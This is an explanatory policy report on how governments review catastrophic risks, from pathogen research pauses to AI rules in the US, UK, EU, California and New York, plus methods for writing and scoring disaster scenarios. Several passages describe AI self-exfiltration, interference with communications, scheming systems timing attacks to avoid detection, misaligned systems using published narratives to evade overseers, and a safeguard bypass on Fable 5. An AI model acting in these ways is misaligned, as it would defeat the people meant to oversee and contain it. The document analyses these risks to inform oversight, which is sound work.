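American officials, though, had only about four months between the main part of Crimson Contagion and the first cases of Covid-19 that doctors noticed in Wuhan, while British officials had more than three years after Cygnus. In four months, American officials could not have built mask factories, but they could have decided which agency would lead.

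### The pause on risky experiments

American officials have reviewed experiments one at a time since the mid-2010s. In October 2014, after a series of accidents with dangerous pathogens at government laboratories, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause initially stopped 21 projects funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH later exempted ten.

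Supporters of such research said it could help scientists recognise dangerous viruses in nature and prepare vaccines. Opponents feared that an infected laboratory worker could start a pandemic, and the two groups disagreed greatly about how likely that was. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory doing this work had a chance of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 of causing a pandemic each year. Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose own laboratory did such work, replied that his research would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

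Even at their closest, these estimates differ by a factor of more than 3 million. Lipsitch and Inglesby started from infections recorded across many high-security laboratories, while Fouchier argued that his laboratory took far better precautions than most. As in the 1969 dispute over how often reactors would fail to shut down, the estimate depended largely on how much an analyst trusted the safeguards to work as designed.

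NIH paid the company Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon's report, completed in 2016, ran to about 1,000 pages. The company found too little data on human error in laboratories to predict how often accidents would infect someone. It therefore compared the risk from modified viruses with the risk from natural ones, without relying on an absolute probability for either.

A comparison of this kind can help officials decide which experiments need the most scrutiny, but it can't show whether an experiment's benefits exceed its risks. If a modified virus is ten times as dangerous as a natural one, the expected harm might be trivial or enormous, depending on how dangerous the natural one is. A government advisory board used Gryphon's work to recommend extra review for a small subset of experiments, and officials designed the next policy around that subset.

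### Three projects in five years

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a new review framework. Before NIH could fund research that might create an especially dangerous pathogen, it had to refer the proposal to a group of experts in the department. The group considered whether the research was scientifically sound, whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. It could recommend funding, changes or rejection.

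The department had reviewed only three proposals by January 2023, when the Government Accountability Office published an audit. Two were influenza projects that the pause had stopped. The department approved both in 2018 without an announcement, and the public learned of the decisions from the journal Science in February 2019.

One reason was the framework's narrow scope. It applied only to pathogens likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, and only if scientists could reasonably anticipate that an experiment would create, transfer or use an enhanced form of one. It excluded some work on vaccines and on monitoring natural outbreaks. It also covered only research that the health department funded, so a private company could do the same experiment without a review. The auditors criticised the department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipated" meant, which left much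 to the judgement of the staff who decided which experiments to refer.

Those staff worked for the agency that wanted to fund the research. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. If a funder wrongly decides not to send a proposal to the expert group, the group can't correct that mistake.

NIH's grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit organisation that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology, shows how this could happen. NIH staff noticed possible risks in the coronavirus research but decided it did not meet the definition. Instead of referring the project to the department, they required the researchers to report certain unexpected results as a condition of the grant. The department's inspector general later criticised NIH's monitoring of the grant. NIH says the viruses in the project were too distantly related to the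 one that causes Covid-19 to have been its source. Either way, the expert group had no chance to question the staff's judgement before the work went ahead.

Three cases were too few to show whether the group judged risk well. The low number doesn't prove that it missed dangerous projects, since few scientists do such work and some may have changed their plans to avoid a review. Rules for AI could also lead to too few reviews. If they covered only models trained with more than a fixed amount of computing, as in the two Senate bills of 2024 and 2025, and developers learned to build equally capable models with less, reviewers might have little to examine while the danger grew.

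### From too few reviews to too many

The White House published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. It covered more pathogens and dropped the requirement that they be "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. Researchers would first assess their own proposals. Their university and then the funding agency would check the assessment, and only the most dangerous proposals would go to experts at the department.

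Screening in stages makes a broad policy practical. Suppose a quick check takes one day of a reviewer's time and a full review takes 60. Checking 1,000 proposals and fully reviewing 20 of them would take 2,200 days, while fully reviewing all 1,000 would take 60,000. The first check is still the weak point, because a researcher who wrongly judges a project safe may prevent anyone else from reviewing it.

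On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an order to replace it. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries that the administration considered a concern or thought lacked adequate oversight. It also suspended such research in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators could lose federal grants for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline.

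Meanwhile, NIH had to apply the order's much broader definition to research it was already funding. Nature reported in July 2025 that the agency had moved to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis, which kills more than a million people a year. Some of those projects may have deserved closer review, but NIH was stopping work before officials had settled how to tell dangerous experiments from ordinary ones. A long suspension could delay treatments for people who are ill now.

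## What reviews of catastrophic AI risk exist today?

Governments have surveyed possible disasters, tested models, negotiated promises from developers and passed laws that make some developers assess their own products. In June 2026, American officials also forced two AI models offline without having published any criteria for doing so, much as they had suspended pathogen research in 2025 before settling which experiments were dangerous.

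To judge how close each of these comes to a catastrophic risk review, it helps to ask whether anyone looks for dangers without waiting for an accident or an application, whether they work through scenarios and publish the results, and whether someone then has to make a decision.

### The survey that Congress ordered

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 told the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess the worst dangers facing humanity. They had to work with senior officials from across the government, including the heads of the FBI, NASA and the National Science Foundation. Under the U.S. Code, their report must contain:

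- experts' estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately
- a comprehensive list of threats, including very unlikely ones
- a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years
- proposals for assessing the risk better in future

*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. A research centre that RAND runs for the US Department of Homeland Security produced the assessment, and the department published it in late October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline.

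For each danger, Willis and colleagues described its causes, its possible consequences, how it was likely to change over the next decade, and what people had done or could do about it. They included a section on why they did not focus on probabilities. The Act let them leave out the estimate for a particular threat if nobody could make a credible one, but it made no such exception for the estimate of total risk.

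The AI chapter mostly treats AI as something that could make other catastrophes more likely or more severe. A model might give useful information to someone planning an attack, pursue a badly specified goal, or make errors that people struggle to notice and correct. The chapter describes how these failures could lead to nuclear war, pandemics, environmental damage and the breakdown of essential services. It also considers "global human disempowerment", which is close to what others call loss of control.

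RAND concluded that, overall, catastrophic risk has been growing and will probably keep growing over the next decade. The exceptions are the risks from supervolcanoes and objects from space, which human activity does little to increase.

The assessment is less useful as a search for neglected risks. Its six subjects closely follow the examples that Congress wrote into the Act, though it mostly narrows "emerging technologies" to AI. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., in *Global Existential Risks* (2024), calls the assessment an excellent starting point but says he worries more about dangers that few people are watching. He also highlights its conclusion that climate change, though serious, is unlikely to cause deaths on a globally catastrophic scale. Comparing several disasters can therefore reduce alarm about one of them as well as increase it.

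The Act's provisions on the assessment don't require any agency to respond to the findings. A separate provision requires Homeland Security to add a strategy to federal emergency plans for meeting people's basic needs after a catastrophe. That could save many lives, but it focuses on coping with a disaster, the same emphasis that Hallett criticised in Britain's pandemic plans.

The next assessment is due by December 2033. A developer that replaced its best model every six months would release about 18 models between the two reports.

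### AI in Britain's risk registers

British officials update their survey much more often. The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) on 14 July. According to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the register contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Some entries reflect lessons from Covid-19. Officials now plan for a pandemic in which an unknown pathogen makes half the population ill, and they put its chance at 5% to 25% over five years.

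AI has no comparable entry of its own because the guide classes it as a chronic risk, along with climate change and antibiotic-resistant infections. Chronic risks gradually wear down the economy, security or people's way of life, while acute risks, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, begin suddenly and need an emergency response. Officials assess chronic risks by a different method in a separate Chronic Risks Analysis.

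AI still affects the acute risks indirectly. The officials responsible for each acute risk must show how chronic problems could make it worse. For example, according to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks and let less skilled people carry them out. The 2026 edition also has new entries for a cyberattack on water infrastructure, an attack on data infrastructure, and a failure of widely used digital systems like the global outage of July 2024. The plans for a cyberattack on water infrastructure would probably help if an AI agent disabled a water company's controls, whether or not a person had told it to.

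The chronic category suits a slow loss of jobs or a growing dependence on AI. It suits loss of control less well, because an AI system might copy itself off a developer's servers in an afternoon. Unlike a plan for restoring the water supply, a plan for loss of control would need to cover who could find the copies, who could order data centres to shut them down, and how to do so if the system was interfering with communications.

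In February 2026 a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In his written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not commit to including them. He said that the science department has its own AI risk register, which includes these scenarios and covers dangers to national security, defence, the economy and society.

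His answer is good evidence that officials have thought about loss of control, but he did not say how likely the scenarios are or what anyone must do about them. It also matters whether the scenarios are in the national register, which businesses, charities and emergency planners use, or in a departmental one, which may reach few people outside the department. Councils similarly learned about Exercise Alice six years too late.

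### Early access to new models

American officials spent 2026 building a different arrangement, focused on the models themselves. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Most of the order deals with cyber defence. It directs agencies to protect their own systems, set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and help organisations such as rural hospitals and local utilities obtain defensive tools.

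Under one section, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which new frontier models are "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The section states that it does not authorise requiring a licence to release a model.

Officials can therefore examine only what a developer chooses to show them. The classified tests also measure only cyber capabilities, so a specialised biology model that could guide a novice through growing a virus might not qualify if it was weak at hacking. This gap may be small while the same general-purpose models lead in both fields, but it would grow if developers trained more specialised ones.

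The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework for sharing models. According to the Center for American Progress, it describes covered models as general-purpose ones that match or exceed today's most advanced. If officials keep updating that comparison, a model could drop out of the category because its rivals improved, while remaining just as useful to an attacker.

Outsiders could not check how officials meant to apply the definition. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation published a coalition letter asking the president to release the framework and develop it openly (ARI, 2026). Conner found that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

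A more basic gap is that the order names nobody who must decide whether a release can go ahead. As Heath pointed out in June, it is unclear what happens after the 30 days. If testers discovered on day 20 that a model could disable a national payments system, officials would have to either persuade the developer to wait or find some other legal power.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department used such a power on 12 June to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using the company's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

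Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. The company believed officials were worried about one way around Fable's safeguards, which essentially involved asking the model to read code and fix its flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known.

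Officials blamed Anthropic's conduct. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes a senior official saying the company's response to the problem had damaged trust. According to the Atlantic Council, another official told Politico that the government had acted only after "begging them for hours". Both sides could be partly right, since a company can respond badly to a minor flaw. Outsiders cannot tell, because the government did not publicly identify a specific threat.

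Anthropic says the US government helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. The company had also warned publicly that nobody could make them perfect and that people would probably find ways around them. Officials therefore had time to decide how serious a bypass would have to be to justify withdrawing a model, and what evidence they would need. If they set such a standard, they never published it.

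Commerce eased the ban in late June by letting a few American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Commerce could bring the controls back if the company broke its promises or circumstances changed.

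Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations. OpenAI had restricted its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Developers still had no legal duty to offer early access, but they now knew that the Commerce Department could take a product offline in an evening.

This was a decision with immediate effect, which most other AI reviews can't produce. But it began with a report about one model and ended in a private agreement, so other developers learned little about how to avoid the same treatment.

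### The accord and the task force

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out four layers of oversight. Companies monitor their models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and try to keep them from entering computer systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks whether these controls work, and so does an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent board committee receives both sets of findings and makes sure the problems are fixed.

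The outside check could catch failures that a company's own staff miss or prefer not to report. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, so two auditors could test equally dangerous models differently and reach opposite conclusions. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so the firms under audit will help decide what counts as passing.

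President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the vice president and the defence and treasury secretaries. The task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. The deadline would be about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The president can extend the task force's work or transfer it to an agency.

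The task force is in some ways the closest the United States has come to applying Livermore's proposal to AI. Senior officials from several departments are looking at a range of risks, and they have enough authority to make agencies respond. But the task force is temporary, whereas Livermore wanted regular reviews. Its charter also casts industry as the main manager of risk and limits the task force to finding ways to strengthen the government's response under existing powers, even though a real search might show that those powers are inadequate.

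Members of the White House AI task force don't seem to agree on how serious the danger is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called prominent AI leaders' warnings about existential risk alarmist, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, told CNBC that the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work. He discussed having auditors report to company boards while officials could still check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

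At its first meeting in October, the task force commissioned a second report, this time from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. NDTV reports that it will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", among other concerns. The task force also plans a system for laboratories to warn the government of breaches, hacks and ways around safeguards. It could supply some of the precursor data that AI lacks, if companies reported minor events as well as serious ones. The White House account of the meeting does not mention any discussion of new laws or rules.

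### Who advises the president

The advisory council could strongly influence how the government understands these risks. The investor David Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, chair it. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) names its first 13 members:

- Sergey Brin of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia
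- Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Dell of Dell, and Safra Catz and Larry Ellison of the software and cloud company Oracle
- the investors Marc Andreessen and David Friedberg, and Fred Ehrsam, who co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase
- Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard, who founded nuclear energy companies
- John Martinis, a physicist known for his work on quantum computers

These people know a great deal about building technology, and some of them can probably find out things about frontier models that no official could. However, the first three lead or founded companies that signed the accord, and the next four come from companies that sell equipment or services for AI. These seven would have to judge whether products that their own companies make or depend on are safe enough.

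Sacks is also an outside participant in the task force, so he will help produce the council's report and then advise the people who receive it. The council could reduce this problem by bringing in specialists in pathogens and AI safety, and by publishing their views separately where they disagree. The nuclear regulator's advisory committee shows why the choice of members matters. Its early warnings depended on people who could say that a proposed reactor might be unsafe without harming their own business.

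### The December deadlines

Task force members met the six companies on 3 December to set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the main ones:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
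| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The auditors may therefore start work a month before there are minimum standards to check against. They could use that month to find weaknesses and influence the standards, or the companies could write standards that match what they already do. If the companies publish the standards, it should be easier to tell which happened.

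The deadlines at least give outsiders something to check, such as whether a company has an auditor on 1 January. It is much harder to check whether the auditor had enough access, or what the board did with a bad result, because the final decision under the accord is made inside the company.

### The federal testing centre

The government already has its own specialists in testing models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government examine early versions of their models, and the centre leads those evaluations, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The department also has a testing agreement with Anthropic.

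The centre can measure what a model can do, but it can't stop a release. The June order weakened its position by letting the National Security Agency decide which models are covered and giving the standards institute only a consulting role. The Atlantic Council says the centre is underfunded and has no confirmed director. Both problems make it harder for the centre to defend its staff or findings when a more powerful agency disagrees.

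The centre publishes some of its evaluations, which lets outside researchers examine its methods. In September 2025 it released an evaluation that compared American models with those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and it later released one of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot. But if the centre kept a weakness in one developer's model confidential, other developers might not learn that their own models shared it.

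A testing centre may also miss dangers that its tests don't cover. For example, staff who measure how well a model writes malicious code may miss an alarming new ability in a field nobody asked them to examine. Searching for new dangers is a separate job, which an underfunded office is likely to postpone when companies are waiting for results.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act makes developers of the most capable general-purpose models responsible for assessing and reducing "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two Senate bills of 2024 and 2025.

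The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that describes one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter has developers go through several steps:

- They identify the systemic risks that a model could pose. They must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- They write scenarios for each risk and test the model.
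- They estimate the probability and severity of the harm, and compare the result with limits that they set in advance.
- They go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable, with a margin for error.
- They send a report on the model to the EU's AI Office.

Suppose a developer decides beforehand that it will not release a model that can guide a novice through every step of making a known virus. Its testers find that the model can guide a novice through all but one. Although the model is below the limit, the developer must still consider whether the tests missed something and whether a user could get past the remaining step with another tool.

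The code therefore contains much of what a catastrophic risk review would need, including scenarios and a required decision. The developer makes that decision first, but the Commission can check it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model or order the company to withdraw it from the European market.

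Companies can refuse to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that they comply with the law in some other way. The public sees less than the AI Office, because developers have to publish only summaries, and only when these are needed to assess or reduce the risk. Each developer also examines its own model, so it may miss dangers that arise when several companies' models interact.

### California and New York

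California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, emphasizes disclosure much more. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and report their assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state's emergency office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

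The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must do so in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
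- by evading the control of its developer or user

These figures match the FRONTIER Act's, so developers must consider many events that would not threaten civilisation. But the words "single incident" exclude some large harms. A model that stole $1.2 billion in one attack could meet the definition, while one that stole $2 billion across ten unrelated attacks of $200 million each would not.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation, but it can't block a model for being too risky. If a developer followed a plan that openly allowed a large risk, Californians would know about the risk, but the law would not require a safer plan.

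New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended law follows California's approach instead. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. New York will have staff whose regular job is to read these reports, but no general power to reject a model.

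Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws. Mondaq's *From Fragmented To Framework* explains that a presidential order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' federal funding. The order left the laws in force. The law firm Pillsbury reported in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill would temporarily override some of these laws. Negotiations in Congress continued into the autumn, so a later bill could remove the duties in California and New York before anyone has learned much from them.

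### The International AI Safety Report

Governments can also draw on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that no single country controls. Published in February, it reviews evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what harm it might cause and how well safeguards work. More than 100 experts contributed, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. More than 30 countries and several international organisations nominated members of the report's advisory panel.

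The report covers misuse, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons; malfunctions, including loss of control; and wider effects on jobs and human autonomy. It also considers several paths AI progress might take by 2030, from a stall to an acceleration. These scenarios describe capabilities, so a planner would still have to work out how faster progress could lead to a particular disaster and which precaution might prevent it.

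The report makes no policy recommendations, by design. That probably makes it easier for governments with very different views to take part, and readers can use the evidence without accepting anyone's preferred law. But no minister has to reply to it. An annual edition is also slow for this subject. The 2026 report appeared four months before the dispute over Fable 5, and shorter updates between editions can only partly make up for the delay.

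The table applies the four questions to each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Looks for dangers unprompted | Uses scenarios | Publishes | Leads to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US survey under the 2022 Act | Yes, every ten years | Partly; describes causes and consequences | Yes | No duty to respond |
| UK registers | Yes | Yes, including loss of control in the departmental register | National register, but little about the departmental one | Mainly emergency planning |
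| US early-access framework | No; developers volunteer | None known | No | None specified |
| June export controls | No; followed a report about one model | None known | No criteria | Yes; binding and immediate |
| September accord | Within each company | Not specified | Some deadlines | Company boards decide |
| US task force and advisers' report | Yes, but temporary | Not yet known | Not yet known | Recommendations |
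| US testing centre | Mostly tests for known dangers | Not its main task | Some evaluations | No power to restrict |
| EU code | Yes, by each developer | Yes | Summaries, where necessary | Developer decides; Commission can intervene |
| California and New York | Developers assess listed dangers | Not specifically required | Developers' plans and assessments | No power to reject a model for excessive risk |
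| International AI Safety Report | Yes | Of AI progress, not specific disasters | Yes | No |

All of these arrangements could still miss some dangers. Suppose several companies sell AI agents that manage electricity use in millions of homes, and a researcher realises that a sudden price change could make them all switch on heating at once and black out the country. No single model would be dangerous, so developers might never include the risk in their assessments. British officials could list it as a possible cause of the national power cut already in their register. In the United States, the researcher could write to the task force while it exists, but none of the arrangements in the table would oblige a federal official to investigate.

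## How would a review write and score AI scenarios?

If a government set up a review body and the researcher worried about home energy agents wrote to it, reviewers would need a scenario, a chain of events specific enough for engineers to dispute and for someone to score. They couldn't do much with a bare warning that AI might black out the country. They would gather hazards, write out how each could cause harm, identify where a precaution could break the chain, estimate likelihood and loss, combine the estimates, and revise them as evidence arrived.

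### Gathering hazards

Reviewers could start from an existing list of AI risks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used 24 types of risk that an earlier team had derived from about 1,700 risks in 74 published frameworks. Reviewers can use such a list to recall subjects they have forgotten, but it contains only risks that somebody has already thought of.

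Koessler and Schuett suggest combining several techniques, including scenario analysis and the fishbone method. In scenario analysis, a team imagines how AI might develop and asks what could go wrong in each future. In the fishbone method, the team starts from a disaster and repeatedly asks what could cause it. The fishbone method seems more likely to identify the risk from the energy agents, since anyone listing the causes of a blackout would soon think of sudden jumps in demand.

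Neither technique is designed for accidents in which every part works as intended. *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses a safety engineering method in which analysts model people, organisations and machines as one control structure and look for ways that control could fail. They would ask who can tell the energy agents to stop and whether the instruction would arrive in time.

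Reviewers will probably find more hazards than they can study, so they also need a way to sort them. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) rates scenarios on two scales. The first measures how many people an event harms and how badly, and the second measures how hard the event is to interrupt. An agent that anyone can unplug at home would rank low on the second scale, while one that had copied itself onto thousands of servers would rank high.

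### From hazard to harm

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) breaks a scenario into a hazard, an event and a consequence. For cyberattacks, the hazard is a model that is good at hacking, the event is an attack that uses it, and the consequence might be damage to critical infrastructure. The hazard does no harm by itself, and defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws.

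Once reviewers have written out the chain of events, they can look for places to break it. Chin distinguishes "upstream" precautions, which act on the model, from "downstream" ones, which strengthen defences or limit the damage. In a power cut scenario, a developer could restrict what its model will do, grid companies could isolate their control systems, and governments could stock spare equipment, which would also help after a storm.

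Chin applies the method to six risks, and the best place for precautions differs sharply among them. When AI gradually displaces workers and leaves people with less control over their lives, the precautions are mostly downstream, because few people would want to prevent useful general-purpose AI from existing. For a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, Chin puts the precautions mainly upstream, such as halting development when models approach dangerous levels of automated research. The takeover pathway comes from a work of fiction, and Chin acknowledges that people who warn of this danger rarely describe the physical steps.

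*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND study by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), covers the part of the chain where Chin offers the least help. It divides the response to loss of control into detection, escalation and containment, and finds gaps in all three. Governments and developers don't agree on the warning signs, and nobody has set a clear threshold at which an incident becomes an emergency. Containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices, which supports Chin's emphasis on acting early.

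Somani and colleagues recommend a shared definition of loss of control, escalation procedures that developers rehearse regularly, protected channels for whistleblowers, and containment measures that people can use quickly. They want governments to track computing resources and consider mandatory incident reporting. Chin's method can show reviewers where a precaution might go, but they would need RAND's questions to learn whether anyone is ready to carry it out. Neither study gives reviewers a probability, and Chin says that the pathways carry no estimates of likelihood or severity.

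Reviewers can test a chain by asking officials to act it out. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who were using a fictional government-backed model for cyberattacks. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, ran one American scenario four times with a simulated committee of top national security officials. Repeating a scenario can help show whether a decision depends on the evidence or on who takes part.

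### Dark speculation

American insurers already estimate losses from disasters that have never happened. In its 2024 request for data, the federal Terrorism Risk Insurance Program described a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time, the size of the blast and the direction of the wind, then asked insurers to estimate the property damage, lost business and medical costs. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes similar exercises for frontier AI, done routinely and on a much larger scale.

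A review would divide the work among three groups. Narrative writers, who could be experts, AI systems or players in a war game, produce a detailed story of a catastrophe. Insurance underwriters estimate how often it would happen and how much it would cost. Decision-makers then receive a summary of the results to inform their judgement.

The procedure runs in rounds:

1. An agency, insurer or non-profit organisation issues one narrative.
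2. Underwriters estimate its probability and the losses it would cause.
3. Meanwhile, they update their estimates for disasters that have actually happened.
4. The organiser combines both sets of figures into a new estimate of the total risk.
5. It publishes the narrative and the figures.
6. It issues another narrative and repeats the process.

A narrative can help people choose precautions only if it has at least one pivotal point, where a different action would have prevented or reduced the loss. In one of Carpenter and colleagues' examples, a terrorist uses an AI model to help make a nerve agent and releases it on the New York subway. If someone were monitoring AI models for such requests, the terrorist's request could prompt security agencies to check laboratories or warn transit systems.

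Carpenter and colleagues separate the writers from the underwriters so that the underwriters can treat a frightening story sceptically and give it a low probability. This separation is probably the most useful part of the design, but it fails if the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. One inflated estimate could then push the total past the level at which a regulator bans a technology. That is most likely in the early rounds, when few other estimates dilute it.

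The Atlanta example supports only half of the proposal, because the insurers had to estimate what the bomb would cost if it went off, but not how likely that was. Underwriters know a lot about the price of buildings and lost trade, but they have no comparable record of AI-assisted attacks.

Detail also makes a probability harder to interpret. The chance of a bomb on a particular corner at 11 o'clock on a particular Tuesday is practically zero, but officials want to know the chance of any similar attack. Reviewers would therefore have to say which variations each scenario covers. They would also have to keep scenarios from overlapping, or they could count the same attack twice in the total.

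### What the model assumes

Carpenter and colleagues support the proposal with a mathematical model. If a type of catastrophe happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected loss is λ × ξ a year. A $500 billion disaster that happens once in 1,000 years has an expected loss of $500 million a year. The model adds up these figures for every type of catastrophe that people have seen or imagined, but leaves out any that nobody has imagined.

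Suppose an analyst who never speculates still has a probability π of noticing an imagined risk. On average, the analyst will understate the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 0.2 in the $500 million example, the average understatement is $400 million a year.

Several assumptions keep the mathematics simple:

- Catastrophes arrive at random and at a constant rate, so an attack today doesn't make another more likely tomorrow.
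- Each round of speculation is independent of the others, and writing is separate from scoring.
- The average loss is finite, which rules out the infinite expected losses in Weitzman's dismal theorem.
- Underwriters make mistakes, but their overestimates and underestimates of losses cancel out.
- Decision-makers are risk-neutral.

Carpenter and colleagues accept that real attacks often come in clusters, because a newly discovered flaw lets attackers strike repeatedly. Damage can also spread, for example from power grids to financial markets. They suggest that attacks by a scheming AI system may still arrive at random, because the system would avoid giving away when it meant to act. Even then, the rate of attacks may not stay constant, because a new model can make them more likely as soon as a developer releases it. Underwriters would need a new estimate of λ for each generation of models.

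The comparison between the two kinds of analyst also proves less than it seems to, because Carpenter and colleagues measure the ordinary analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate, not the true risk. If the true expected loss were $50 million a year and the underwriters estimated $500 million, they would be off by $450 million, while an analyst who ignored the risk would be off by only $50 million. Speculation improves the estimate only if the people scoring the stories are reasonably accurate, and Carpenter and colleagues say the best test is to try it.

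They also warn that terrorists could learn from published narratives, and that a misaligned AI system might use them to choose a route its overseers hadn't described. Keeping some narratives private would reduce these dangers, but outsiders couldn't check those narratives.

### Three experts and two averages

Consider an AI-assisted attack that cuts a region's power for weeks and costs $500 billion. Expert A puts the yearly probability at 1 in 100, Expert B at 1 in 1,000 and Expert C at 1 in 100,000. Before averaging these figures, reviewers should ask each expert to divide the estimate into steps, as in a nuclear analyst's event tree. With invented figures, the answers might look like this, where each step assumes that the earlier ones have happened:

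| Step | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone makes a serious attempt this year | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| An AI model gives them the help they need | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 |
| They cut the region's power | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The power stays off for weeks | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Whole scenario | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

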